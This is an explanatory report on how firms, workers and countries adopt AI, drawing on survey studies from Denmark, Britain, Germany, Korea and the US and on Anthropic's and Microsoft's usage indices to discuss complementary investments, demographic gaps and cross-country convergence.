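Chatterji and colleagues measured intangible capital because, in theory, the return on a new technology depends on complementary investments. Two investments are complements if each raises the return on the other. Suppose AI alone would raise a firm's profit by $100 per worker and reorganizing the work alone would add nothing, but doing both would add $600. A firm that only tries AI would gain $100 per worker and might conclude that AI isn't worth the trouble. In the fixed-cost model, a firm can raise g by spending more on F, and a large firm can spread that spending over more people.

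The idea comes from research on computers. Coyle and colleagues' working paper *More than just plug and play* (2026) describes a 2002 study by Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt, which found that firms became more productive only when they invested in information technology, organization and workers' skills together. In 2021, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson argued that such investments make measured productivity dip before it rises, a pattern called the J-curve.

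Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each produce one unit a year. For two years, six of them stop producing to clean up data, write new procedures and train their colleagues. In the third year they return to their old jobs, and AI and the new procedures raise the firm's output to 108 units.

| Year | Output | Output per worker | Running total compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1.00 | 0 |
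| 1 | 94 | 0.94 | −6 |
| 2 | 94 | 0.94 | −12 |
| 3 | 108 | 1.08 | −4 |
| 4 | 108 | 1.08 | +4 |

Measured productivity falls by 6 percent for two years, and the firm doesn't get its money back until halfway through the fourth year. The dip is partly an accounting error. The six workers were producing clean data and better routines, which accountants rarely count as output. If they did, and valued the work at its cost, output per worker would have stayed at 1.00 in years 1 and 2. From year 3 the statistics overstate the productivity gain, because they count all of the extra 8 units as higher productivity when some of it is a return on the 12 units invested earlier.

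A firm that gives up at the end of year 2 has seen only losses. Large firms can usually afford to wait longer. If the job takes six people whatever the firm's size, those six are also a smaller share of a large firm's workforce. Pulito and colleagues cite research by McElheran and colleagues showing that early adopters of AI in American manufacturing went through such a J-curve, and that management practices and the firm's age affected its shape. Whether adopters end up more productive is a separate question.

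The J-curve can explain disappointing results only for a limited time. In year 1, a firm that is building something valuable looks the same as one that is wasting its money, so the theory is hard to test until the gains arrive. A better test at this stage is whether firms that already had the complements adopted sooner.

### Tests in Denmark and Britain

Pulito and colleagues linked two surveys of Danish private firms with at least five employees to government registers of firms and workers. Statistics Denmark collected 2,326 responses in 2023 and 1,907 in 2024. About one firm in five responded, but the registers cover every Danish firm, so the researchers could compare respondents with the whole population and weight the answers to match. They used firms' characteristics from 2022, before the adoption they were trying to explain.

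One study separated generative AI from "core AI", which includes machine learning and machine vision. Core AI usually requires data systems and specialist staff, while a firm can try generative AI cheaply. Larger firms and firms with better digital infrastructure adopted both kinds more often. Firms with more science and engineering graduates were more likely to adopt core AI, while those with more graduates in other subjects were more likely to adopt generative AI.

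Large firms still have an advantage in adopting generative AI, which is hard to reconcile with the simplest fixed-cost model, in which a cheap chatbot removes that advantage. The reason may be the complements to the software, since even a firm with a $20 subscription has to decide which documents employees may upload and who checks the answers. By 2024, about half of the firms surveyed used generative AI, so the set-up cost was manageable for many of them.

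Education mattered mainly for the decision to adopt. Among firms that had adopted, larger and more digitally mature firms used a wider range of AI technologies, but firms with more graduates did not use a noticeably wider range. This is consistent with the finding that large companies use less ChatGPT per employee, since a big manufacturer may use AI in its design office, call center and factory while thousands of its workers never use it. One weakness of the Danish study is that its measures of digital maturity come from the surveys themselves, so some firms may have become more digital because they adopted AI.

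In the British study, Coyle and colleagues tested the role of management using a survey that scores firms from 0 to 1 on how they handle problems, track performance, set targets, and train and promote staff. They compared each firm's 2020 score with its use of AI in 2023, so the use of AI could not have improved the score. The panel contained 7,525 firms with at least 10 employees.

Half of those firms said AI was "not applicable" to their business, and only 8.6 percent used it in their processes. The main analysis compared users with firms that thought AI was applicable but had neither tested nor used it. After other exclusions, 1,292 firms remained, about a third of them users.

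A firm whose management score was one standard deviation higher in 2020 was about 4 percentage points more likely to use AI in 2023, among firms of similar size, age, industry, region and productivity. The score also predicted the use of cloud computing, but less than half as strongly, and did not predict the use of robots, specialized software or specialized equipment. Tracking key performance indicators and setting targets were the practices that mattered most for AI. Among firms with several sites, those that let individual sites decide on new products were more likely to use AI than those that decided everything at headquarters.

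Labor productivity in 2020 did not predict adoption once the researchers took management and the other characteristics into account. The raw averages were £268,800 per worker at adopters and £193,500 at non-adopters, but productivity varied enormously within both groups. The result suggests that a firm's capacity to absorb AI matters more than its past performance. The American evidence is less clear-cut. Companies with higher revenue per employee adopted ChatGPT Enterprise more often, but the link weakened when the researchers compared companies in narrower industries, and it was small next to the effect of company size.

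Management also leaves most of the variation in adoption unexplained. The British equation explained only about 2 percent of it, even with size, industry, age and region included alongside management. In the panel, 93 percent of AI users also used cloud computing, but only 11 percent of cloud users used AI. Cloud computing therefore seems to be nearly necessary for AI adoption but not sufficient.

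Coyle and colleagues offer an alternative reading of their results. AI was new in 2023, while about 70 percent of firms already used cloud computing. Well-managed firms may simply adopt any new technology sooner, and their advantage may fade as suppliers simplify the product and firms learn from each other. If so, badly managed firms would adopt AI later but catch up. But if AI continues to need a lot of supervision, because its output varies and someone has to check it, poor management could limit a firm's use of AI for as long as the management stays poor.

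### What firms say gets in the way

Firms' own accounts of why they haven't adopted AI are more direct evidence than statistical predictors. Earlier ONS research found that the most common obstacles in Britain were difficulty identifying uses for AI, cost and a lack of expertise. In June 2026, about 18 percent of businesses with 100 to 249 employees said a lack of expertise had delayed adoption, and between 7 and 14 percent in each size band mentioned cost. Far fewer mentioned regulation or employees' concerns. Among businesses with at least 10 employees, 41 percent reported no barriers.

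The OECD lists more barriers. According to Gibson, small businesses lack finance, digital infrastructure and specialist skills, and firms also struggle with implementation costs, unclear legal requirements and existing systems that are hard to connect to AI.

These answers fit the fixed-cost model reasonably well if F is mostly time and knowledge. A firm that doesn't know what to use AI for has to pay someone to find out, and the search costs roughly the same whether the answer will benefit 10 people or 1,000. Few firms would list it as a cost. A fixed cost of this kind would also explain why firms that track performance are more likely to adopt AI, since a firm that already knows how long each task takes can more easily see where AI would help.

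A high share of mid-sized firms lack expertise, probably because a firm with 150 employees is large enough to attempt a real AI project but too small to have its own specialists. Smaller businesses with simple uses, such as a café asking a chatbot for menu ideas, don't need specialists.

Firms can report only the barriers they have noticed, and the published ONS results leave out businesses that haven't tried to use AI. A badly run firm is unlikely to name its own management as the problem. The statistical studies are therefore better evidence on organization and size, while the surveys are better evidence on what stops firms that have already tried to use AI.

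Many firms that lack expertise are trying to acquire it. About 62 percent of British businesses that cited a lack of expertise as a barrier were training or retraining their staff to use AI, compared with 26 percent of those that reported no barriers. But only 11 percent of businesses with at least 10 employees said that more than half of their staff had received any such training.

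## Which workers use AI

Within a firm that has adopted AI, some employees use it every day and others never do. In August 2026, 53 percent of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 percent used it daily, according to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Gallup, a polling company, recruits its panel by random sampling. It has asked about AI every quarter since spring 2025, so its results show how quickly such figures become outdated.

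| How often employees use AI at work | August 2025 | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least a few times a year | 45% | 50% | 53% |
| At least a few times a week | 23% | 28% | 32% |
| Daily | 10% | 13% | 16% |

The earlier columns come from two Gallup articles by Kemp, *AI Use at Work Rises* and *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*. The August 2025 figure for daily use is already more than a third too low, and the figure for any use is about 15 percent too low. Recently published figures can also be out of date. In October 2026, *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) reported a two-year study by Gallup and two other organizations in which 28 percent of employees used AI at least weekly, but Gallup's August survey had already found a larger share using it several times a week.

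Frequent use is growing faster than the number of users. *The Organizational Transmission of AI* (Makridis 2026) uses data from more than 30,000 members of Gallup's panel to compare people's answers from one survey to the next. Of those who had used AI once a year or less, 75 percent gave the same answer in the next survey, 16 percent had become occasional users, and 8 percent used it at least a few times a week. Seven percent of frequent users had stopped. The surveys were annual until 2025 and quarterly after that, so these rates can't be used to predict how many people will still be non-users in a given future year.

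### Occupation, pay and education

AI use differs most between kinds of work. Henseke (2026), in *From Exposure to Adoption*, used the European Working Conditions Survey, which consists of face-to-face interviews with about 36,600 workers in 35 countries, mostly from the first half of 2024. Twelve percent used generative AI at work, from under 3 percent in Bosnia and Herzegovina to about a quarter in Luxembourg. When Henseke divided workers into five groups by their occupation's exposure to AI, 1.5 percent of the least exposed group used generative AI, compared with nearly 25 percent of the most exposed.

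Those levels are badly out of date. Earlier research that Henseke cites found that the share of workers in Britain using AI rose from 15 to 24 percent between the third quarter of 2023 and the second quarter of 2024, so even the month of the interview affected the results. Henseke estimates from Eurostat's 2025 data that about 15 percent of all Europeans aged 16 to 74 used generative AI for work. The share among people with jobs must have been higher.

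Earlier rankings of occupations by AI use have held up better than earlier estimates of how many workers use it. In early 2026, Makridis found that about 57 percent of Americans in computer and mathematical jobs used AI frequently, compared with 44 percent in business and finance, a little over 20 percent in office and administrative jobs, and below 15 percent in personal care and transport.

The income gap in frequent AI use has widened. In 2023, frequent use ranged from about 8 to 11 percent across most household income groups. By early 2026, it had reached nearly 46 percent in households earning at least $180,000, but only about 19 percent in those earning less than $48,000. The odds of frequent use were about 3.6 times as high in the top group as in the bottom one, compared with roughly 1.4 times between the ends of the 2023 range. A late start alone would not have raised this ratio,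 so poorer workers seem to be adopting AI more slowly or heading toward a lower final level of use.

The gap between ranks is closer to what a late start by employees without management duties would produce. In 2023, 16 percent of senior leaders and 8 percent of these employees used AI frequently. By the end of 2025, the shares were a little over 40 percent and a little over 20 percent, so the odds ratio rose only from about 2.2 to about 2.6.

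### Age, education and gender within similar groups

AI use differs between young and old workers, and between graduates and non-graduates, partly because they hold different jobs. Researchers try to remove this effect by comparing workers who are alike in other respects. The table gives the remaining gaps, in percentage points, from three surveys that define AI use differently and apply different controls. The age column compares workers about 30 years apart.

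| Survey | What counts as use | Younger vs older | Graduates vs others | Men vs women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, July–December 2024 | Any AI-based tool | about +11 | +25 (vs no qualification) | about +6 (increase in use since 2019) |
| South Korea, May–June 2025 | Generative AI for work | +32 | +13 (vs high school) | +7 |
| United States, 2023 to early 2026 | AI at least a few times a week | about +6 | +9 to +16 (vs no degree) | +2 to +3 |

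Suh and Oh (2026) surveyed 5,512 workers in Korea for the Bank of Korea and reported the results in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*. Of these workers, 51.8 percent had used generative AI for work at some point and 37.4 percent had done so in the previous week. Income made no difference once Suh and Oh accounted for occupation, education and age. They recruited from a commercial web panel, whose members are presumably more comfortable online than the average Korean worker, so the true rates at the time may have been lower. Usage has probably risen since, as the survey is a year and a half old.

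In the German survey, master craftspeople and technicians were the most likely to use AI, ahead of graduates. Their rate was about 35 percentage points higher than that of workers without any qualification. The survey's definition of AI includes tools that produce diagnoses and robots that work alongside people, which may explain part of this.

In Henseke's European data, 13.8 percent of men and 9.7 percent of women used generative AI at work in 2024. Comparing men and women with the same education and seniority widened the gap from 4.3 to 5.6 points, because women's qualifications should have made them more likely than men to use AI. Comparing people in the same occupations, with similar tasks and employers, narrowed it to 4.0 points. Differences in the jobs that men and women hold therefore explain little of the gap.

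Henseke also finds that the gap is 7.5 points in the most exposed occupations and about zero in the least exposed. This is partly arithmetic, because a group in which 1.5 percent of people use AI cannot have a gap of four points. If half the workers in the most exposed group were men, about 29 percent of men and 21 percent of women there would use AI. Men would then be about 1.4 times as likely as women to use it, about the same ratio as in the whole workforce.

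In Denmark the gap was larger. Humlum and Vestergaard (2024), in *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers*, surveyed 18,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations and found that women were 16 percentage points less likely than men to have used ChatGPT for work. According to Henseke, the gap remained between colleagues with the same mix of tasks.

These gender gaps may already be shrinking. Henseke cites a later cross-national survey by Bick and coauthors that found much smaller differences in late 2025. He suggests that women may have started using AI later than men rather than settled at a lower level of use. The surveys used different methods, so this is encouraging but not conclusive.

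### Formal and informal adoption

Workers can get AI from their employer (formal adoption) or start using it on their own initiative (informal adoption). Informal adoption was rare with earlier workplace technologies such as robots and mainframes, which workers could not supply themselves, but anyone with a browser can use a chatbot.

Arntz, Baum and colleagues (2026) measured both routes in *Low Barriers, High Stakes*, a discussion paper from the German research institute ZEW. They contacted about 98,000 employees between July and December 2024 and got 9,410 usable interviews, three-quarters of them online. They linked the answers to administrative records and weighted them to match the workforce by skill, age and firm size. Respondents reported how often they used several kinds of AI tool, which one was most important and whether their employer had introduced it. If so, Arntz and colleagues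 counted them as formal users.

In the German survey, 64 percent of employees used an AI tool, but only about 20 percent used one often or always. The 64 percent is far above the 12 percent that Henseke found for Europe in the same year, mainly because the German definition is much wider and includes translation software and voice assistants. Only a third of users mainly used a tool that their employer had introduced.

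| | Non-users | Informal users | Formal users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI often or always | 0% | 23% | 45% |
| Have a college degree | 19% | 36% | 33% |
| Do complex jobs | 41% | 60% | 57% |
| Are women | 56% | 51% | 48% |
| Work in public service | 35% | 32% | 21% |

Formal users are similar to other users, and both groups differ from non-users. Formal adoption has therefore not brought in a different kind of worker, but it is associated with heavier use. Formal users make up a third of all users but, based on the figures above, about half of frequent users.

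Workers with formal tools were also about 8 percentage points more likely to have had training in the past year, and they rated AI's benefits to their speed, output and quality 0.4 to 0.5 points higher on a scale from 0 to 4. They were more likely to have an AI system assign their tasks, schedule their hours or assess their performance, though this was rare overall. When Arntz and colleagues compared workers in the same workplace, the differences in training and supervision disappeared, but those in intensity and perceived benefit remained.

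Both informal and formal adoption can widen inequality. Informal adoption favors people with the education, confidence and freedom to experiment. Informal users also often lack support, which may be why 41 percent of them use AI only rarely. Formal adoption could offset this by reaching people who would never have tried AI on their own, but in Germany it has mostly led the same sort of people to use AI more intensively. Formal adoption also adds a gap between employers, because public-sector workers are less likely to get AI from theirs.

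These comparisons cover one point in time, so they can't show what would happen if an employer gave AI to everyone. Employees who were already enthusiastic may have persuaded their boss to buy the tool. Some informal users may also have employer-provided tools that they consider less important.

### Does equal access close the gap?

Price is unlikely to be the main reason that less educated workers don't try AI. Chatbots are available for free, and text tools of this kind are the most common AI among informal users, yet those users are still nearly twice as likely as non-users to have a degree. Price could still limit how much people use AI, since free accounts have usage caps and weaker features.

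A second test compares people whose employers all provide AI. In February 2026, Gallup surveyed 23,717 American employees. In organizations that made AI tools available, 67 percent of leaders used AI at least a few times a week, compared with 52 percent of managers and 46 percent of employees without management duties, according to Kemp's *AI in the Workplace*. Leaders and ordinary employees in these organizations both use AI more than their counterparts in the workforce as a whole, but the odds of use are still about 2.4 times as high for leaders as for ordinary employees, compared with about 2.6 times in Makridis's data for all workplaces. Access seems to raise everyone's use without doing much to narrow the gap. However, an organization can offer AI without giving every employee an account.

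Neither comparison is an experiment, but Humlum and Vestergaard ran one within their Danish survey, between November 2023 and January 2024, to test whether workers avoided ChatGPT because they underestimated it. They took expert estimates of how much time ChatGPT could save on particular job tasks, checked them for Danish conditions, and showed them to a random group of participants. The estimates changed what these workers believed about the tool but not how much they used it.

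Workers surveyed by Humlum and Vestergaard thought ChatGPT could halve the time needed for about a third of their tasks, but the gains they expected were only weakly linked to whether they used it. Non-users most often gave employers' restrictions and a need for training as their reasons. Women were more likely to mention training, and men were more likely to mention restrictions. If those answers are accurate, an employer that lifts a ban without offering training could widen the gender gap in use.

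The experiment changed workers' beliefs about the time savings but not their use of ChatGPT, so something other than ignorance of those savings was holding them back. Humlum and Vestergaard conclude that it was restrictions, training needs "or other frictions", but they did not randomly assign training or remove any restrictions, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. It is also three years old, and the free version of ChatGPT was much weaker then than it is now.

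Arntz and colleagues cite several studies, including Otis and coauthors (2024), that found women less likely to use generative AI in nearly all sectors, and they say differences in familiarity largely explain the gap. This is compatible with the Danish result, because being shown a list of a tool's time savings doesn't give anyone practice using it. In Denmark, Pulito and colleagues found that younger and more educated people rated their own knowledge of AI higher, so familiarity may also contribute to the age and education gaps.

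In another experiment, Dillon and colleagues gave workers access to Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into office software. Henseke reports that access reduced the time they spent on email but did not change the number or mix of tasks they did. The experiment provides evidence on how far access alone changes a job, but not on whether access narrows gaps between groups of workers.

### Training, employers' rules and the work itself

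Much of the disagreement in this literature is about how much it matters what employers do beyond providing a license. Makridis found that workers who said their organization had communicated a clear AI strategy were 27 percentage points more likely to use AI frequently than otherwise similar workers. Among employees with access to AI tools in Kemp's data, 78 percent of those who strongly agreed that their manager supported AI use were frequent users, compared with 44 percent of the rest. Among those who strongly agreed that AI fitted their existing systems, 88 percent were frequent users, compared with 55 percent of the rest.

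These gaps are large, but they are probably bigger than the effect of a strategy or a supportive manager, because daily AI users are more likely to have read their company's AI plan and discussed it with a manager. Gallup, where Makridis works, also sells management training and advice, so it has an interest in the finding that managers matter. Still, only 26 percent of American employees said in August 2026 that their organization had communicated a clear plan, so most employers could still try communicating one.

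European researchers disagree about what limits workers' use of AI. Arntz and colleagues found that a worker's education and job mattered much more than the size, location and workforce of the establishment. Henseke reports that Bick and coauthors identified employers' encouragement as the main reason American workers use AI more than European ones. Both could be right, because a workplace's size and location are poor guides to whether its managers encourage AI. Henseke's own study linked AI use to both personal and workplace factors. In occupations with the same exposure to AI, higher education, more analytical work and a greater say in workplace decisions were each associated with more use. The effect of general workplace training was no longer statistically significant once Henseke considered all the factors together. That training was mostly not about AI, so the result doesn't settle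 whether AI training would help.

The kind of work people do is the best-supported explanation for who uses AI. In Europe, AI use differs by about 23 points between the most and least exposed occupations, nearly six times the gender gap. Kemp (2026) reported in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* that frequent users spend less time searching and writing, but most noticed no change in how much they collaborate. Workers whose jobs involve little searching or writing therefore have less to gain from AI.

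Non-users give similar reasons. Among Americans who have AI available at work but never use it, 39 percent don't believe it can help with their job, compared with 22 percent of infrequent users. Non-users are also more likely to have ethical objections (43 against 25 percent). Worries about privacy and security are common in both groups, at 43 and 38 percent, so they may do more to limit use than to prevent it. Some of the 39 percent are probably wrong that AI can't help them, but the Danish experiment suggests that correcting them would not be enough to get them to use it.

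Unfamiliarity and restrictive rules are obstacles to adoption that can change within a few years, so the gender gap and much of the age gap could close as training spreads and AI becomes routine. Low exposure is likely to limit use for longer. A care assistant who spends the day lifting, washing and talking to residents would have little use for a chatbot even with a free account, good training and an encouraging manager, and would need a different kind of AI to become a heavy user.

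## Differences between countries and regions

People in rich countries are much more likely to use AI than people in poor ones, and the gap is not closing. Microsoft estimates that 28.8 percent of working-age people in the Global North (roughly, the richer countries) used generative AI in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 16.2 percent in the Global South, as reported in IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

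Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, publishes a second set of estimates from its own usage logs. They cover only Claude, but they measure how much people in each place use it. Microsoft's estimates, which cover most AI products, measure only the number of users.

### The AI Usage Index

Anthropic's AI Usage Index divides a place's share of Claude use by its share of people aged 15 to 64:

AI Usage Index = share of Claude use / share of working-age population

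A country with 0.2 percent of global Claude use and 0.05 percent of the world's working-age population scores 0.2/0.05 = 4, so its use per working-age person is four times the world average. Scores for US states are based on shares of national totals, so they can't be compared with countries' scores.

The index is relative, so if every country doubled its use of Claude, every score would stay the same. It also counts conversations rather than people, so a score of 4 could mean four times as many users, or the usual number of users who each chat four times as often.

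Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) published the first scores in *The Anthropic Economic Index report* in September 2025, based on a random sample of a million conversations held that August on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat product.

| Country | Index | US state | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | 7.00 | District of Columbia | 3.82 |
| Singapore | 4.57 | Utah | 3.78 |
| Australia | 4.10 | California | 2.13 |
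| United States | 3.62 | New York | 1.58 |
| Indonesia | 0.36 | Maryland | 0.98 |
| India | 0.27 | Minnesota | 0.77 |
| Nigeria | 0.20 | Bottom quarter, including Alabama and Iowa | 0.21–0.42 |

Singapore's use per person was about 23 times Nigeria's. Within the United States, use per person in the District of Columbia was 18 times that in the lowest state.

Income explains most of the differences between countries. Appel and colleagues fitted a line to the logarithms of the index and of GDP per working-age person and found a slope of 0.69, with income accounting for 71 percent of the variation. A country twice as rich as another therefore tends to use Claude about 1.6 times as much per person, and one ten times as rich about five times as much. The true slope may be steeper, because the fit left out countries with fewer than 200 conversations in the sample, including many small, poor countries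 where people barely use Claude.

Among US states the slope was 1.8, but income explained less than half of the variation. The mix of jobs predicts use better. In data from November 2025, Anthropic (2026) found that a state with twice the share of computing and mathematical workers had about 28 percent more Claude use per person, and that this share alone accounted for nearly two-thirds of the variation.

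### The convergence test

Claude use became more even across US states between August and November 2025, when the Gini coefficient of the states' scores fell from 0.37 to 0.32. To estimate how long the remaining gaps would last, Anthropic (2026) tested whether states that started low were growing faster, using this equation:

ln(index now) = α + β × ln(index three months ago) + error

A state with average use has an index of 1, so the log of its index is 0. Every three months, the log of each state's index is multiplied by β, so states move toward the average if β is less than 1, and the gaps between them persist if β is 1. The table shows what would happen to a state that starts with an index of 4.

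| β | Source of the value | Time to halve the gap | Index after 1 year | Index after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.77 | Simple regression | 8 months | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 0.89 | Correction for noise | 1.5 years | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| 0.99 | Benchmark for older technologies | 17 years | 3.8 | 3.1 |

The simple regression may exaggerate convergence because the scores are noisy. A state that scored high in August partly by luck will tend to score lower in November, even if nothing has really changed. Anthropic corrected for this by predicting each state's August score from its mix of occupations and using the prediction in place of the score. This raised β to 0.89, or to 0.86 with states weighted by population. Only the 0.89 estimate differed from 1 at the 10 percent significance level.

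From these results, Anthropic estimated that states would reach equal use in two to five years, roughly the time it would take for gaps to shrink by 90 percent. Anthropic described this as about ten times faster than the spread of important technologies in the 20th century. The comparison is loose because the 50-year benchmark for those technologies comes from research by Kalyani and colleagues on how slowly hiring for technology-related jobs spread across the country. People can start using a chatbot long before any employer in their state advertises for AI skills.

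The equation also assumes that every state is heading for an index of 1. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that use depends on the mix of jobs, which changes slowly. Suppose one state starts at 4 and settles at 2, while another starts at 0.25 and settles at 0.5. The test would show convergence because both states move toward the average, but the gap would shrink from sixteenfold to fourfold and then stay there. Until the movement slowed, the test results would look the same as if the states were catching up fully.

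Some of the apparent convergence may also come from programmers changing products. The geographic data cover only Claude.ai, and coding has been moving to Claude Code, an agent. Anthropic counts Claude Code use with its API, the channel through which software calls the model. Between August 2025 and February 2026, the share of computing and mathematical tasks fell by 18 percent on Claude.ai and rose by 14 percent in the API. A programmer in Virginia who switched to Claude Code would lower Virginia's score while probably using more AI. The correction for noise doesn't remove this effect, because the correction relies on the same mix of occupations.

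Convergence has already slowed. Using data from February 2026, Anthropic (2026) revised its estimate of the time to roughly equal use to five to nine years, which corresponds to a β of about 0.89 to 0.94. The five leading states' share of per-person use fell from 30 percent in August 2025 to 24 percent in February 2026. A later Anthropic report, with data up to early June 2026, used a different sampling method and included no new index scores or convergence estimate.

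The gaps between countries have not narrowed. They hardly changed from August to November 2025, and by February 2026 the top 20 countries had 48 percent of population-adjusted use, up from 45 percent. One likely reason for the contrast with American states is that the states share a language, a currency, the same products at the same prices and many of the same employers, while countries often share none of these.

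### Microsoft's estimates

Microsoft estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during a given period. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which adjusts anonymized data on Microsoft users for differences in access to computers and in mobile use. The paper's estimates cover 147 economies.

The adjustments greatly affect the estimate. In a simplified version, if 30 percent of a country's Windows users use AI and half of its working-age people have a computer, then 15 percent of working-age people use AI on a computer. If including phones raises the number of users by half, the total is 22.5 percent, and if it doubles the number, the total is 30 percent. The assumption about phones matters most where few people own computers, which is also where Microsoft has the fewest devices to observe.

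Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) gives figures up to March 2026, and news reports on the September edition add those for the second quarter.

| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in points | Ratio of rates | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 | 1.97 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 | 2.00 |
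| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 | 2.08 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 | 2.09 |

AI adoption grew by 2.8 percentage points in the North and 1.3 in the South in early 2026, which Microsoft describes as growth more than twice as fast in the North. In relative terms, the rates grew by 11 and 9 percent. The odds ratio between the two, which would stay constant if the South were adopting AI later but at the same pace, has risen slightly. The South therefore seems to be adopting AI a little more slowly as well as later, though the ratio almost stopped rising in the latest quarter. If the South's odds keep growing at the past year's pace, the South will take about three years to reach the North's current rate.

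AI adoption grew much faster in some economies than the averages suggest. Twelve of the 15 economies with the fastest growth between the first half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026 were in Asia. They included Laos (up 31 percent), Vietnam and Cambodia (both up 25 percent), compared with 20 percent for the North. Adoption in South Korea rose by 43 percent, then by another 3.5 percentage points in the following quarter to reach 40.6 percent. The United States ranked 21st, at 33.0 percent.

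The United Arab Emirates and Singapore had the highest AI adoption rates in the second quarter, at 73.3 and 64.3 percent (อินโฟเควสท์, 2026). IT之家 gives 70.1 percent for the Emirates, but that figure is from the previous quarter. The higher figure is consistent with *UAE pulls ahead in global ranking on AI adoption* (Jassem, 2026), which describes the Emirates as moving further ahead of Singapore.

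### When one company's users stand in for everyone

Anthropic's index depends on how popular Claude is as well as on how much people use AI:

AI Usage Index = (AI use per person, relative to the world) × (Claude's share of AI use, relative to the world)

If people in two countries use AI equally, but Claude has 10 percent of the market in one and 2 percent in the other, the first country's score will be five times as high. The convergence test has the same problem, because a state could climb either when its residents start using AI or when they switch from ChatGPT to Claude.

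Anthropic's and Microsoft's rankings differ as one would expect. Israel leads on Claude use but came 13th in Microsoft's figures for early 2026. The United Arab Emirates leads in Microsoft's data but was not among the top 20 countries for Claude use. In August 2025, Claude use per person in France was about half the American level, but Microsoft estimates that 47.8 percent of people in France used AI in early 2026, compared with 31.3 percent in the United States.

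Microsoft's data include people who use other companies' chatbots, which makes its estimates a better guide to overall use. However, Misra and colleagues acknowledge that Microsoft's customers may not resemble everyone else. Microsoft adjusts its estimates to account for people who use only phones or Apple computers. It also has limited coverage of Russia, Iran and parts of China, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026).

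These biases have different causes, so findings that the two sources share are more credible than findings from either one alone. Both find that AI use rises strongly with income, and neither finds that poorer countries as a group are closing the gap.

### Cities, rural areas and college towns

Rural Americans were about as likely to use AI in early 2026 as people in the Global South. Microsoft estimated that 16.2 percent of working-age people in rural areas used it, compared with 32.9 percent in urban areas, according to Route Fifty's *Report shows steady, yet uneven, AI adoption across US* (2026). The odds of using AI were about 2.5 times as high in urban areas as in rural ones, a larger ratio than that between the Global North and South. Axios (2026) reported rates of 13.1 percent in rural Minnesota and 28.4 percent in the state's metropolitan counties. Among counties with at least 10,000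 residents, the 15 with the highest rates all had a college or university.

Nearly all rural Americans have electricity, and most have internet access and speak English, so a lack of these can't fully explain why some places lag in AI use. Differences in jobs, age and education probably explain much of the rural gap. Microsoft's method could also miss rural residents who use AI only on their phones.

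Microsoft's *United States AI adoption shows steady growth, but distribution remains uneven* partly attributes the country's rank of only 21st to this unevenness. But unevenness can't explain much of the ranking, because if every rural county matched the metropolitan average, the national rate would rise from 31.3 to 32.9 percent, enough to move the country up to 19th.

Differences between the leading states are much smaller in Microsoft's data than in Anthropic's. Maryland (36.3 percent) is slightly ahead of Utah (35.7 percent) in Microsoft's data, but Utah's Claude use per person was nearly four times Maryland's in August 2025. Texas (34.1 percent) is also ahead of California in Microsoft's data, which Fortune (2026) presents as a surprise, since California has far more AI companies. California's score for Claude use was more than twice that of Texas. Both rankings could be right if slightly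 more Texans use AI but Californians use it more heavily or prefer Claude.

### Why poorer countries use AI less

People can't use a chatbot without an internet connection. Microsoft's figures put the share of people online at 90.1 percent in the North and 65.7 percent in the South. Assuming that all AI users are online, the share of internet users who used AI in early 2026 was

- North: 27.5 / 90.1 = 30.5 percent
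- South: 15.4 / 65.7 = 23.4 percent

The ratio between the two falls from 1.8 to 1.3, so internet access accounts for about half of the relative gap. This calculation is partly circular, because Microsoft already uses internet access to adjust its estimates. The result is still consistent with the finding by Misra and colleagues that people in lower-income countries who are online use AI a good deal, which they interpret as substantial latent demand.

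Better internet access would remove only one of several constraints on AI adoption that tend to occur together in developing economies. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* also lists weak electricity, data, skills, management and institutions. The World Bank recommends that these countries adapt "small AI", meaning cheap tools for specific tasks, to local languages and needs instead of building frontier models. Such tools would probably run on modest devices, so they could spread even where electricity and connections are unreliable. Anthropic's index and Microsoft's estimates may not capture this use well.

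Income affects how much people can pay as well as whether they are online. A $20 monthly subscription takes 0.3 percent of an annual income of $80,000 and 12 percent of an income of $2,000. As in rich countries, price probably limits heavy use more than occasional use. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* found that the gap in AI use with the Global North widens sharply in countries where GDP per capita is below $20,000.

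Language also seems to matter. The same Microsoft report found that, even after adjusting for GDP and internet access, adoption was lower in countries such as Malawi and Laos, whose main languages have little text for training models. Models have improved a great deal in some other languages. Accuracy in Japanese on a standard knowledge test rose from about 50 percent with GPT-3.5 Turbo to 80 percent with GPT-4o, and the gap with English shrank from 20 points to 9. On a harder test, GPT-5 did slightly better in Japanese than in English. Over roughly the same period, AI use in Japan grew quickly, and ChatGPT use in South Korea surged after the release of GPT-5.

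Microsoft cites better language support as a key reason for the growth in AI adoption in Asia. The timing is consistent with this, but the newer models also improved in other ways, and Japan introduced national AI policies around the same time. Microsoft's multilingual benchmark covers 14 languages, including Swahili and Yoruba but not Lao or Chichewa, the most widely spoken language in Malawi. Progress in Japanese is therefore weak evidence about what speakers of Lao or Chichewa can expect. Adoption in Laos grew rapidly in the past year, from a low base, which suggests that poor language support delays adoption but does not prevent it.

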